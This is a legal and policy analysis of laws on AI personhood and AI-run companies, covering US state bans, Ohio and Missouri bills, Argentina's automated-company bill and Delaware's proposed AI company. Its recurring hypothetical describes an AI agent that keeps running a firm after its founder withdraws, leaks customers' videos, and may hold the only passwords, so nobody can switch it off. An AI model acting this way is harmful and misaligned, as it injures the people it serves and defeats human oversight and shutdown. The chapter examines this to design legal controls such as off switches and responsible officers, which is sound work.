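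## Laws that refuse legal personhood to AI

The European Parliament considered giving robots legal personality in 2017. In a resolution of 16 February, it asked the European Commission to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another option was to create a legal status for robots "in the long run", under which the most advanced autonomous robots would be "electronic persons" and would have to make good any damage they caused. The resolution had no legal force, because only the Commission can propose European laws of this kind.

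In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law, ethics and other fields published an open letter urging the Commission to reject the idea. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They also rejected each legal model for electronic personality. A robot with the status of a human being would acquire human rights. The status of a company would not suit a robot, because people represent and direct a company. A trust would still need a human trustee. Bayern would dispute the point about companies, since he thinks a company can operate without people directing or representing it.

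The Commission left electronic personality out of the AI strategy it published later that month. Its expert group on liability advised in 2019 that the idea was unnecessary, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality.

### Idaho, Utah and Tennessee

Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho was the first, in 2022. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho", and neither shall animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements". The 2026 edition has the same wording. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, mainly wanted to stop campaigners from protecting animals and natural resources by winning them some of the rights of a person, according to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*.

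Utah's 2024 law has a similar origin. Debele's *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a measure against the "rights of nature", the movement to give rivers and other parts of nature legal rights. The House passed it 58 to 11 and the Senate 19 to 6, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) provides that "a governmental entity may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" any of eleven categories, including AI, weather and astronomical objects.

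Utah's definitions make this ban broad. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of "a person other than an individual", so an AI system cannot have the legal status of a human being or a company. Under the definition in the Utah Code (2026), the ban binds courts, the Legislature, local councils and any agency that makes rules or decides cases. In Hohfeld's terms, a Utah court has no power to make an AI system a legal person. The ban hardly restricts the Legislature, however, because a later majority can repeal it.

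North Dakota banned legal personhood for AI in 2023, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's bill became law on 28 April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to FastDemocracy, although the Regulatory Review essay still listed it as pending in June. In Tennessee's statutes, the word "person" now excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine". An earlier version of the bill would also have defined "life" and "natural person", as LegiList's *SB 837* shows.

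### A company run by an agent under these laws

Suppose two companies, Captioner and Subline, own each other and the agent runs both, as in Bayern's second construction. The bans on AI personhood in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee would apply to the agent, but the construction doesn't require the agent to be a legal person, because the companies hold the money and the contracts. None of the three laws restricts who or what makes a company's decisions.

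Idaho's ban on legal personhood for AI does not apply to Captioner, because an LLC is not an AI system just because one runs it. The law also preserves the status of any company or other business entity that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. If Captioner registered in 2026, an opponent could argue that this clause does not protect it, but Captioner would need that protection only if the ban applied to it.

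The gap is especially odd in Tennessee. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists companies' experiments with AI chief executives among the reasons for the bill. Yet the sponsors meant companies to remain persons, and the version in the Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) states this explicitly. The law may stop an AI agent from holding a title that company law reserves for "persons", and the model LLC act defines a manager as a person. Bayern's plan avoids this problem because it appoints no manager.

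A hostile judge could still use these laws against a company with no human members. Scherer argues that courts would reject such a company as absurd, and a judge in Utah could now support that conclusion by citing the Legislature's refusal to recognise AI as a legal person. That argument might work against a company with no members at all, but it would be less persuasive against two companies that own each other, since each has the member that the LLC statute requires.

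Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four states that prohibit AI personhood but call the situation unstable. They point to a proposal in Delaware for a company run entirely by an AI agent, which they think would give the agent a corporation's rights in practice, or personhood "by proxy". A court could still dissolve the company without asking whether the agent had any rights, so this arrangement would differ from personhood. But they are right that a ban on AI personhood does not prevent an agent from using a company's powers.

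### Bills that would bar AI from running companies

Ohio's House Bill 469 covers the company as well as the agent. According to Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, its main rules are:

- An AI system cannot be a legal person, and the law declares it "nonsentient".
- It cannot serve as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, or in a "similar role", and any such appointment is void.
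- It cannot own or control property, and its assets belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.
- The owner or user answers for harm it causes, while the developer may be liable for defects.
- Owners must keep proper oversight and control of any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety.

Captioner's agent would have difficulty avoiding the ban on company roles. The phrase "similar role" seems to cover the agent even if the founder says that it holds no post and that the company merely follows an agreement that refers to the agent's decisions. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), a summary for Ohio's legislators, describes the ban as one on "having a leadership position in a business entity".

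Ohio's bill would make the agent's appointment void, but it does not dissolve the company, put anybody else in charge or set a penalty. Captioner would still exist, with £30,000 that nobody was entitled to spend, and the agent would carry on posting videos. A customer could ask a court to appoint a receiver, and it would help his case that the agent's own appointment was void. Wyoming's law for DAOs requires dissolution when no human being is in control. A state that combined this rule with Ohio's ban would come much closer to preventing a company from continuing with nobody lawfully in charge.

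The rules on property and harm also have a loophole. The bill's definition of an "owner" includes companies, so Captioner could count as the owner of its own agent and pay for the leak from its own £30,000. But the definition also includes anyone who "creates" or "deploys" a system. The customers would argue that the founder did both and is still liable after withdrawing. If a court agreed, she would remain liable, but the ruling would give her no way to stop the agent.

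These rules could do more against an agent that has a wallet but no company. The Treasury lost its sanctions case over Tornado Cash because nobody could own the contracts. Ohio's rule would give an agent's money a legal owner, whom a court could order to hand it over. But the court still couldn't move the money if only the agent had the key.

A founder could still get round the ban in two ways. She could register Captioner in Virginia, because an Ohio court ordinarily applies the law of the state of registration to questions about who manages a company. Or she could appoint a human manager who approves everything the agent proposes. Under the duty of oversight, that manager's inattention could be grounds for a negligence claim, but only after something had gone wrong.

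The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists hearings on the bill in October and November 2025. The bill was still in a House committee the following spring, and it lapses at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it.

Missouri's "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" appeared in several bills. One, described in LegiList's *SB 1474*, would have barred AI from holding company office or owning property, and attributed its assets to people or organisations. A House committee approved another 9–0 in March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The Senate passed a third, SB 1012, on 6 May, but FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence* records that the House Emerging Issues Committee voted against it six days later. Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026) reports that the only AI measure to pass that session was a ban on advertising AI as a therapist.

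Oklahoma's HB 3546 is closer to Idaho's law. It denies personhood to AI but preserves the status of companies, according to BillTrack50. The House passed it 94 to 2 in March 2026, and LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3546* showed no final Senate vote by June. South Carolina and Washington have considered bills with Utah's list of eleven categories.

| Measure | Status | Would it bar an AI agent from running a company? |
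|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | In force | No |
| North Dakota, 2023 | In force | No |
| Utah, 2024 | In force | No |
| Tennessee, 2026 | Enacted | No |
| Oklahoma HB 3546 | Passed the House only | No |
| Ohio HB 469 | In a House committee in spring 2026 | Yes, but the company would survive |
| Missouri SB 1012 | Rejected by a House committee | Yes |

Congress has passed no law on AI personhood. Federal policy could still affect the states, because President Trump set up a task force in December 2025 to sue them over their AI laws. Mike Moon, who sponsored one of the Missouri bills, said his bill did not go against the president's wishes, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

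### The supporters' reasons

Sponsors most often argue that legal personhood would let people shift blame onto AI. Cody Maynard, who wrote Oklahoma's bill, told Public Radio Tulsa (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026) that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He feared that the operator of a self-driving car might blame the software for a crash. Thad Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, told News From The States that courts must be able to find that a human being did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

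American law already treats AI systems as things, so an operator cannot escape liability by blaming the software. The bans on AI personhood mainly stop a court or legislature from changing this by accident. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) reports on a legislator's narrower plan to stop people from avoiding criminal responsibility by using AI to commit the crime. Such a rule would not need to mention personhood.

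Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes an economic version of the argument about blame. His abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them. Suppose the law required each entity to hold £10,000, and the founder split Captioner into 40. Together they would hold £400,000, but if one caused a £400,000 leak, the customer could collect only £10,000. Zucca adds that many entities may run on the same model, so one defect could make all 40 leak at once.

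This is a good reason not to give AI systems limited liability. But a founder can already form 40 ordinary LLCs, and the laws in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee don't address that. Ohio's bill would let a claimant pursue a parent company that deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary. But Captioner and Subline are each other's parent company, so a claimant who pursued the parent of one would be pursuing the other.

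Some sponsors also have religious reasons. Claggett relies on the belief that God made human beings in his image, and Mark Pody, the Senate sponsor in Tennessee, wanted to distinguish machines from "God-created life". These beliefs explain why a legislator might deny AI personhood permanently, whatever it becomes able to do. They do not help to decide who may manage a company, because companies are already legal persons without having souls.

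### The critics' objections

Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, argues in The Regulatory Review that legislatures are settling an open scientific question by statute. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. Ohio's bill would forbid anyone to consider an AI system conscious, and it makes no exception for future systems.

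His objection is strong against Ohio's and Missouri's bills. It is weaker against the other laws and bills he groups with them, because those of Idaho, Utah and Tennessee contain no statement about consciousness. A legislature can deny personhood to AI without deciding whether AI has experiences, just as it can grant personhood to a company that has none. Ohio could delete the declaration that AI is "nonsentient" and keep the ban on AI managers, because that ban protects human control whether or not the AI is conscious.

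Rost also objects that none of these measures expires or requires a scientific review. He compares them to a 1996 rule that stopped American health officials from using federal money to promote gun control. The rule did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for such research fell by 96 per cent. The comparison is loose, as he partly admits, because the state bills do not address research funding. He is more convincing when he suggests that a ban should lapse after ten years unless the legislature renews it, or that a report from a body such as the National Academies should trigger a review. Supporters of the bans would lose little by agreeing, since AI systems had no legal personality before the bans and would not gain it merely because one lapsed.

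Utah's law also faces a court challenge, which was still pending in June 2026. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional. The group argues partly that the Legislature has taken over a question that belongs to the courts. If the group wins, Utah's judges could again consider whether an animal, and perhaps an AI system, is a legal person, but they would not have to decide that it is.

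*Legal Personhood of Potential People* objects that the states that refuse personhood to AI have also granted it to embryos. If an embryo qualifies because of what it may become, an AI system might qualify for the same reason. A legislator could consistently answer that only a human being's potential counts, but that answer relies on species rather than potential.

Businesses object mainly to the rules on liability. At the hearing on Moon's bill, the Missouri Chamber of Commerce complained that unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and deter investment. In *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, Bos (2026) testified for NetChoice, an internet trade group, against a different bill, Senator Joe Nicola's SB 1012. She told the House Emerging Issues Committee on 12 May that it would create an "untenable regulatory and liability regime", and the committee rejected it the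 same day. SB 1012 would also have regulated political advertising and health care, according to Leader Publications, so its defeat doesn't show that legislators wanted AI systems to run companies. Plain bans on AI personhood have passed easily, partly because they cost businesses almost nothing, but a law on who may run a company would face opponents like these.

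## Argentina's bill for automated companies

Several American states have tried to keep AI out of company law, but in 2026 Argentina's government sent the Senate a bill that would recognise automated companies, which need no employees for their ordinary operation. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports that the bill would replace the whole companies law, in force since 1972, and would also recognise DAOs and move paperwork online. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister in charge of deregulation, is behind the bill.

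The government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, May 2026) keeps people in most of the positions from which somebody could stop a company. President Milei promoted something more dramatic in his *Financial Times* article of June 2026, which described companies in which human shareholders are optional.

### Shareholders and liability

Under Article 1 of the draft, a company exists when "one or more persons" agree to contribute to a lawful activity and to share its profits and losses. A company counts as a person, and Article 24 lets one company own another. Captioner could therefore have Subline as its only shareholder, with no human shareholders. Milei's description is accurate to that extent, but it also fits most subsidiaries of ordinary companies.

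Captioner would still need shareholders, so Bayern's plan for an LLC with no members would be hard to carry out under Article 1. His plan for two companies that own each other might work better. Argentina's current law prohibits companies from creating capital by taking shares in each other, but the draft's section on relations between companies has no such rule. Both companies would still need managers, though, and the draft limits who can manage a company.

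Article 14 defines an automated company as a company of any type that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, without needing employees or "human resources" for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its bylaws and include the word "Automatizada" in its name, which at least warns customers. It is liable with its own assets for damage its agents cause.

That last rule is mostly ordinary company law, but it differs from English law, which does not extend vicarious liability to the acts of an AI system. Captioner's customers in Argentina could rely on Article 14 and would apparently need to show only that the company's agent caused the damage.

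They might still collect very little of a £400,000 loss, since Captioner has £30,000 and Article 18 gives its shareholders limited liability. Article 30 lets the shareholders choose the company's starting capital, and Article 14 requires no insurance. A registry would have to register a simplified company within 24 hours of receiving its papers. The founder could divide her business among 40 automated companies in a week, which is the danger Zucca sees in giving AI entities limited liability.

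### Whether an AI agent can be a director

Reports disagree about who could sit on an automated company's board. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites University of Buenos Aires researchers who concluded that the text sent to the Senate allowed boards of AI agents instead of people.

The general rules in the May draft do not allow this. Article 88 entrusts a company's management to "human or legal persons", and an AI agent is neither. A company can manage another company, but under Article 92 it must appoint one human to do the job permanently, and it is liable for what that person does. The same article bars DAOs from managing other companies, so a founder could not put a DAO's software in charge by appointing the DAO as manager. A company with a single manager must also name a deputy, unless it has a separate supervisory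 body. Captioner would therefore normally start with at least two people in named posts.

Some of the confusion may come from Article 102, which lets managers use AI to carry out operations and make decisions. Captioner's agent could set every price and choose every supplier without being a director. The managers would remain liable, and would have a duty to configure the system and oversee both it and its results. They could also override the agent, because it acts only on authority they can withdraw.

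Article 2 makes this less certain. It treats the draft's rules as defaults that bylaws can change, even where a rule does not mention this, and courts must resolve doubts in favour of that reading. A founder could use it much as Bayern uses the default rules in American LLC law, by naming the agent as manager in Captioner's bylaws and arguing that the bylaws override Article 88. A court should probably reject the argument, because other articles assume a manager whom the company can sue and whom a criminal conviction can disqualify. Adding a sentence that makes Article 88 mandatory would remove the doubt.

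The version that reached the Senate may also differ from the May draft. If the researchers in Buenos Aires are right, the government relaxed the rule on directors before the Senate debate began.

Even the May version would not guarantee much supervision. Suppose Captioner's founder is its manager and reads the agent's records once a month. The customers could sue her, but Article 101 excludes strict liability, so they would have to prove she was at fault. The article also protects managers who make business decisions in good faith, with enough information and by a suitable procedure. She would struggle to show that she had enough information after four weeks without reading the records. A manager who read them every morning but misunderstood them would have a much better defence, though the customers would be no better off.

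### How a court could stop an automated company

The Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's draft makes an automated company easier to find than many of the organisations that American regulators have pursued. A company without a physical office must register an electronic address, and legal papers sent there bind it. The CFTC, by contrast, had to serve Ooki DAO through a chat box. Companies must also publish their managers' names, so a judge who ordered Captioner to stop the uploads would know whom to summon if they continued.

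Under Articles 124 and 125, a judge could go further and appoint an observer, a joint manager with a veto, or a full manager who replaces the existing ones. The judge can do this without first hearing the company, which would matter if its agent might otherwise move the money. This power is close to an American court's power to appoint a receiver. But only shareholders, managers and members of the supervisory body can ask for it. Customers whose videos were leaking could not, and would have to rely on an ordinary order telling the company to stop.

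Article 3 lets a court set aside the company's separate personhood and make its shareholders or controllers pay when, for example, somebody uses the company to break the law or defeat other people's rights. Claimants do not have to prove intent to defraud or cause harm, which would help them against a company whose decisions came from software. A founder who sold her shares but still dominated Captioner through special ties to it could count as a controller under Article 25.

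The customers would still have to show that somebody had *used* Captioner in one of these ways. A founder who registered 40 companies with almost no money in any of them would seem to have done so, but one whose agent unexpectedly started posting videos might not have. Article 3 also requires courts to apply the remedy sparingly, and each ruling applies only to its own case, so the next customer would have to prove the same thing again.

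Articles 16 and 17 provide for liquidation, the most drastic remedy. A company whose stated purpose is criminal is void. A company with a lawful purpose must dissolve if crime becomes its continuing and main activity, and a court can order this on its own initiative, without waiting for a conviction. The judge then appoints a liquidator to sell the assets and pay the debts, and anything left over goes to the state for public education. Managers and shareholders are liable for unpaid debts, except shareholders who prove their good faith.

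These articles would be suited to dealing with an automated company that had turned to fraud. They would probably not dissolve Captioner, because its main activity is still subtitling, even if some of the leaks were crimes. The good-faith exception could also protect a shareholder who left everything to the agent and asked no questions. An automated company will have many such shareholders if this type of company works as its promoters hope.

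The draft also prevents companies from escaping these powers by choosing foreign law. Shareholders of a private company can choose another country's law to govern their relations with one another, but not to govern liability to outsiders, insolvency, dissolution or supervision by the state. Argentina would therefore keep more control over its companies than the internal affairs doctrine leaves an American state over companies registered elsewhere.

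All of these powers depend on somebody noticing the problem, and the draft is weak on this point. Article 2 forbids registries from issuing rules that restrict what the law allows. Each company's public file contains no accounts, and a registry can demand them only where the law provides for it. Article 266 places only certain corporations in regulated industries under permanent state supervision. Unless Captioner were one of these, no official would have a routine reason to check what its agent was doing.

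### The chapter on DAOs

The draft treats DAOs as a separate type of company for organisations that run partly or wholly on a "protocol", such as a set of smart contracts. A company that only keeps its records on a blockchain does not qualify.

Article 260 requires a DAO to have at least one human legal representative, who acts for it when human intervention is needed. This gives a court a person to contact, but the representative need not hold a key to the contracts or be able to pause them. He is liable only for deliberate wrongdoing, for abusing his powers, or for breaking the law, the bylaws or his instructions. If a contract malfunctioned on its own and emptied a customer's account, the DAO would owe the money, but its representative probably would not.

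The chapter is much stricter about identity. Only people who have identified themselves can acquire a DAO's tokens, and the DAO's system must always link each holding to a named owner. A new DAO has six months to get this working before it risks losing its registration. If it later removes the mechanism, it dissolves automatically once the change is on the register. These rules would have made it easier to find the token holders behind Ooki DAO, but not to stop its software.

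Argentina's chapter contains neither of Wyoming's override rules. The closest provision is Article 265, under which a DAO dissolves if it permanently loses access to its smart contract through no fault of its members. The article would cover a lost administrator key, but it less clearly covers members who deliberately gave up their access, as the developers of Tornado Cash did. In either case, the DAO would dissolve after it had lost the means of stopping its software.

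Article 264 would also limit regulators' access to the protocol. They could not inspect parts protected by intellectual property or trade secrecy without a court order. A DAO run by an AI agent could claim this protection for the model and its instructions, which an inspector would want to see.

### The rival bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, a bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), would also recognise automated companies and give them limited liability. It would update the 1972 law instead of replacing it, and it starts from the principle that every company must have a responsible human who lives in Argentina.

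| | Government's draft, May 2026 | Deputies' bill |
|---|---|---|
| People required | One or more managers, human beings or companies that act through one | A human compliance officer who lives in Argentina |
| If the post is vacant | A deputy, the supervisory body or a shareholder steps in | After 30 days, those who tolerated the vacancy lose limited liability |
| Insurance | Article 14 requires none | Compulsory above a size or level of risk that regulations will set |
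| Records of the AI's decisions | Article 14 requires none | The company must keep enough to reconstruct important decisions |
| Anonymous DAOs | A DAO cannot register without a way to identify its members | Whoever runs or profits from one is liable without limit |

The compliance officer would be responsible for the lawful operation of the AI system and for the company's duties to tax authorities, workers and consumers. Suppose Captioner's officer resigns on 1 March and the agent leaks the videos on 10 March. If nobody has replaced the officer after 30 days, the managers and shareholders who tolerated the vacancy would become personally liable for debts that arose during it, apparently including those from the leak. The founder could have to pay the missing £370,000 herself. Appointing a new officer would restore her protection against later debts but would not end her liability for the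 leak.

This is a better incentive than a fine on the company, because it threatens the people who can fill the post. It would work less well if the only shareholder were another company with no money. The Cámara de Diputados' bill partly addresses this by requiring each company to identify the human beings who own more than 10 per cent of it or control it in some other way. An application that leaves them out is incomplete. Two companies that owned each other, with no human owner or controller, should therefore fail to register. However, a founder could name herself at the start and try to withdraw later.

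The officer has considerable liability but no stated power. Article 21 does not let him overrule the managers, and it does not require the company to give him the passwords. A sensible candidate would insist on both before taking the job, but the founder could choose a careless or desperate one because that person might not insist on either.

The insurance rule has a similar gap because it would exempt smaller businesses, which are the least able to pay for a large accident. A regulator might well exempt Captioner because it has only £30,000. The threshold would work better if it depended on how much harm an agent could do rather than on the volume of business.

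The duty to keep records would help more directly, because a court could find out when the uploads began, what instruction led to them and whether anybody had seen a warning. Companies could also put their most important algorithms on a voluntary register, and the officer would then be presumed to have been diligent. This presumption is generous, since a company can describe its software accurately and still supervise it badly. The registry could audit at most 5 per cent of companies registered under the simplified procedure each year, and at that rate an average company could expect an audit about once every 20 years.

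### Kargieman's committee and off switch

Emiliano Kargieman, the founder of the Argentine satellite company Satellogic, reportedly proposed stronger human control in a paper on automated companies. His design included a human committee and an off switch. The government's bill reportedly included neither, and neither appears in the May draft's articles on automated companies and on AI in management.

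Under Article 102, Captioner's manager must supervise the agent and has every right to shut it down, but she may not be able to. If only the agent has the passwords to the servers it runs on, neither her order nor a judge's would have any practical effect. A compulsory off switch would add to the duty of supervision by requiring the company to preserve the physical ability to stop the agent as well as the legal right.

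A switch would not be enough, because it would not undo the leak. A committee could reverse particular decisions or put another system in charge. It would need members who were available at short notice, and a clear rule about whether one of them could act alone. If three members had to agree and met once a month, the delay would be the same as with a founder who reads the records once a month. Any law requiring such a committee would also have to specify who appoints it, because members chosen by a founder who profits from the agent may be slow to switch it off.

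The deputies' bill requires an officer to answer for the system, whereas Kargieman's proposal focuses on people who can stop it. A legislature could combine the two by giving the means to stop the system to the person who would be liable for not using them.

### Milei, Harari and Suleyman

Milei has been in a public dispute over automated companies with the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division. Both had warned about legal status for AI before Milei's article appeared.

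At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Harari argued that the law has long treated companies as persons, but that this was a convenient fiction because human beings made the decisions. He said an AI system could manage a bank account, bring lawsuits and run a company with no human executive or shareholder, which would make the fiction real. He also asked what other governments would do if one country allowed AI-run companies and those companies wanted to trade abroad.

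His second point is more serious for Argentina's neighbours. Even a country that refuses to create automated companies would have to decide whether to let Argentine ones open bank accounts, buy land and sue its citizens. Refusing them would be awkward because they would have the same legal personhood as any other Argentine company. If Delaware adopts the proposal under discussion there for a company run by an AI agent, other governments will face much more pressure.

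In an August 2025 essay, Suleyman argued that developers will soon be able to build AI systems that seem conscious but aren't, and that many users will believe they are conscious and campaign for their rights. He wants developers to build AI for people and to avoid making it seem like a person. Applied to companies, his worry would be that an agent with its own business, money and lawyers would seem more like a person than a chatbot does, making people more reluctant to switch it off.

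This objection is weaker against the bill's text than against Milei's description of it. As iProfesional points out, the company would be the legal person, and a program such as ChatGPT would not gain personhood. But when politicians call such companies "non-human", the confusion that worries Suleyman becomes more likely.

Sturzenegger, speaking for the government, told senators on 24 June that there was no reason to think automated companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). They may not make more mistakes, since an agent could easily send fewer wrong invoices than a tired clerk. But safety also depends on what happens after a mistake, and an agent can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before a manager notices.

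A better argument for Milei's side is that some AI agents already hold cryptocurrency without having any legal form, and people will use agents to do business whether or not Argentina recognises those businesses. If the business is a registered company, a court has somebody to summon, but if it is only an agent with a wallet, there is perhaps nobody. If registration is cheap and useful enough, it will attract some founders who would otherwise have stayed outside the law.

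This is a good argument for a register, but it does not support Milei's optional shareholders. Registration makes an agent easier to control because it ties people and property to the business, and making any of those people optional reduces that benefit. A register would also attract mainly founders who were willing to be traced. Even the Dutch East India Company, which came up in Milei's dispute with Harari, had directors whom the state could dismiss.

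### The August retreat and the end of the session

According to Muñoz, senators questioned the government's assurances at the June hearing, raising objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that the bill then stalled until August, when the governing party revived it in committee despite criticism of Sturzenegger's projects.

Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) describes a clash over the bill between Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, and Nissen, a lawyer who used to run the company registry in Buenos Aires. Perfil called the automated company one of the most disputed parts of the bill. A week later, specialists gave the committee conflicting opinions, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026).

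On 19 August the government backed down on allowing automated companies with no human participation. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that companies using AI would be legally required to have a responsible person. Bullrich wanted outsiders dealing with a company run by AI to always be able to identify somebody to hold responsible.

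The concession is a little puzzling if the Senate was working from the May draft, which already required managers to be human beings or act through one. It makes more sense if the researchers in Buenos Aires were right and the later text allowed boards of AI agents. Senators may instead have wanted one named person to answer for the AI system in particular, like the compliance officer in the deputies' bill. In either case, making a person responsible would not provide Kargieman's off switch unless the amendment also required the company to give that person the means to stop the agent.

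Congress's ordinary session ended on 30 November 2026, and neither chamber is known to have voted on the bill. Milei called an extraordinary session for December, but Congress can use such a session only for matters on the president's list (El Litoral, *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira*, 2026). The 11 items on his list include the budget, electoral reform and a bill to repeal laws that Sturzenegger considers obsolete, but not the companies bill (Ámbito, *Por decreto, Javier Milei convocó a sesiones extraordinarias*, 2026).

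The bill is still pending, however, because a bill that neither chamber has passed normally lapses only at the end of the following parliamentary year. Senators can therefore return to it when ordinary sessions resume in March 2027. Until Congress passes a version of it, a founder who wants an AI agent to run her business in Argentina has to register an ordinary company and name people to manage it.

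## Companies owned by people and run by AI agents

Argentina's government wants AI agents to do a company's work under managers who are human or act through a human. Officials in Delaware have drafted a law that would make the agent itself the manager, under an owner. Other states and countries will take notice, because 68 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, were incorporated in Delaware in 2022, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

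The proposed legal form is the artificial intelligence company (AIC). Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced it in *Fortune* in July 2026 with John Nay, head of Norm Ai, which builds AI for legal work. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that agents will do business whether or not the law provides for them, and that a legal identity gives anyone they harm "a defined target" for a claim. The details are in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June that has no sponsor or number yet.

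### The owner's duties

An AIC has exactly one owner, called its "member". During the trial period, the member must be a company or other entity formed in Delaware, so Captioner's founder would have to own Captioner through such an entity.

The draft blocks both of Bayern's constructions in their simplest form. An AIC with no member dissolves immediately, and its operating agreement cannot change this, whereas an ordinary LLC's agreement can change the 90-day rule. An AIC also cannot own another AIC. But the draft does not expressly stop Captioner from owning an ordinary LLC that owns Captioner. Officials would probably refuse such an application if they noticed, but the application form does not have to name the applicant's own owners.

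The owner must give the AIC enough capital at the start and add more whenever it runs short. To count as "adequately capitalized", an AIC must:

- be able to continue in business;
- have enough capital for the kind of business it does;
- be able to pay its debts as they fall due;
- have assets worth more than its liabilities plus a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets; and
- hold at least that minimum in cash or something close to cash.

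If the minimum is $250,000 and an AIC has liabilities of $400,000, it needs assets of more than $650,000, including $250,000 in cash. It cannot pay its owner a dividend that would take it below that level, and an owner that knowingly accepts one must return the excess.

The agent must document every action in a signed record. The owner must keep these records, including all the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the trial ends. Krista Griffith, a state representative who helped prepare the bill, said that a lawyer would review the records, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The June draft doesn't require this review. Unless a later version does, nobody would have to read the records until something went wrong.

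The draft would help people who sue an AIC by presuming that the AIC knows whatever its agent knows or could work out, and that the agent intended its acts and their foreseeable consequences. Otherwise, an AIC accused of fraud could argue that software cannot intend anything. These presumptions do not apply to the owner.

### When the owner has to pay

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a lawyer and the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, that the liability shield would be the incentive for companies to take part. As with an LLC, owning an AIC does not by itself make the owner liable for its debts. If the AIC was adequately capitalised when the harm occurred, claimants also cannot argue that it was only the owner's tool or acted as the owner's agent.

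The owner can lose this protection in several ways. If the AIC was short of capital, claimants can make those arguments, though they still have to win them. Even with enough capital, the owner is not protected if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful" violation of the law, which the draft defines to include cases where the violator should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. The owner is also liable if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's registered purpose. It also remains responsible under other laws for its own conduct, which could include careless supervision. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez mention only the exceptions for capital, fraud and willful violations, so their summary makes the protection sound stronger than it is.

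Critics think the liability protection is still too strong. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, told Delaware Public Media that it would encourage companies to use riskier models.

The critics are too harsh in one respect, because the owner of an ordinary LLC has no general duty to keep adding money to it. Their objection is stronger for managers. A human manager who personally injures somebody can be sued even if the company is bankrupt. An AIC has no human manager to sue, and the draft puts only an owner with a liability shield in the manager's place.

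### Admission, suspension and expulsion

AICs could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary trial in which officials supervise a new kind of business and can exempt it from some rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each company would have 24 months to complete its test.

A committee with ten voting members would decide which companies to admit. The Secretary of State would chair it and choose two other members, and the governor would choose four. The attorney general, the chief justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission would hold the remaining seats. Because the governor also appoints the Secretary of State, he would directly or indirectly choose seven of the ten members, and six votes are enough for a decision. The committee would normally decide within 30 days, and nobody could appeal.

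It could exempt an AIC from Delaware's regulations and licensing requirements if the agency responsible for each rule agreed. The draft excludes only banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz conceded that it could, but said he did not believe any company would try.

The draft protects consumers by allowing an AIC to test its service only with companies and other organisations. Before dealing with them, it must disclose its owner's name, the liability shield, the date the test ends and how to complain. A customer that goes ahead agrees to bring any dispute to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury. Captioner could operate under these rules because it sells subtitles to companies. But an employee who appeared in one of the leaked videos would not have received these disclosures or agreed to any terms.

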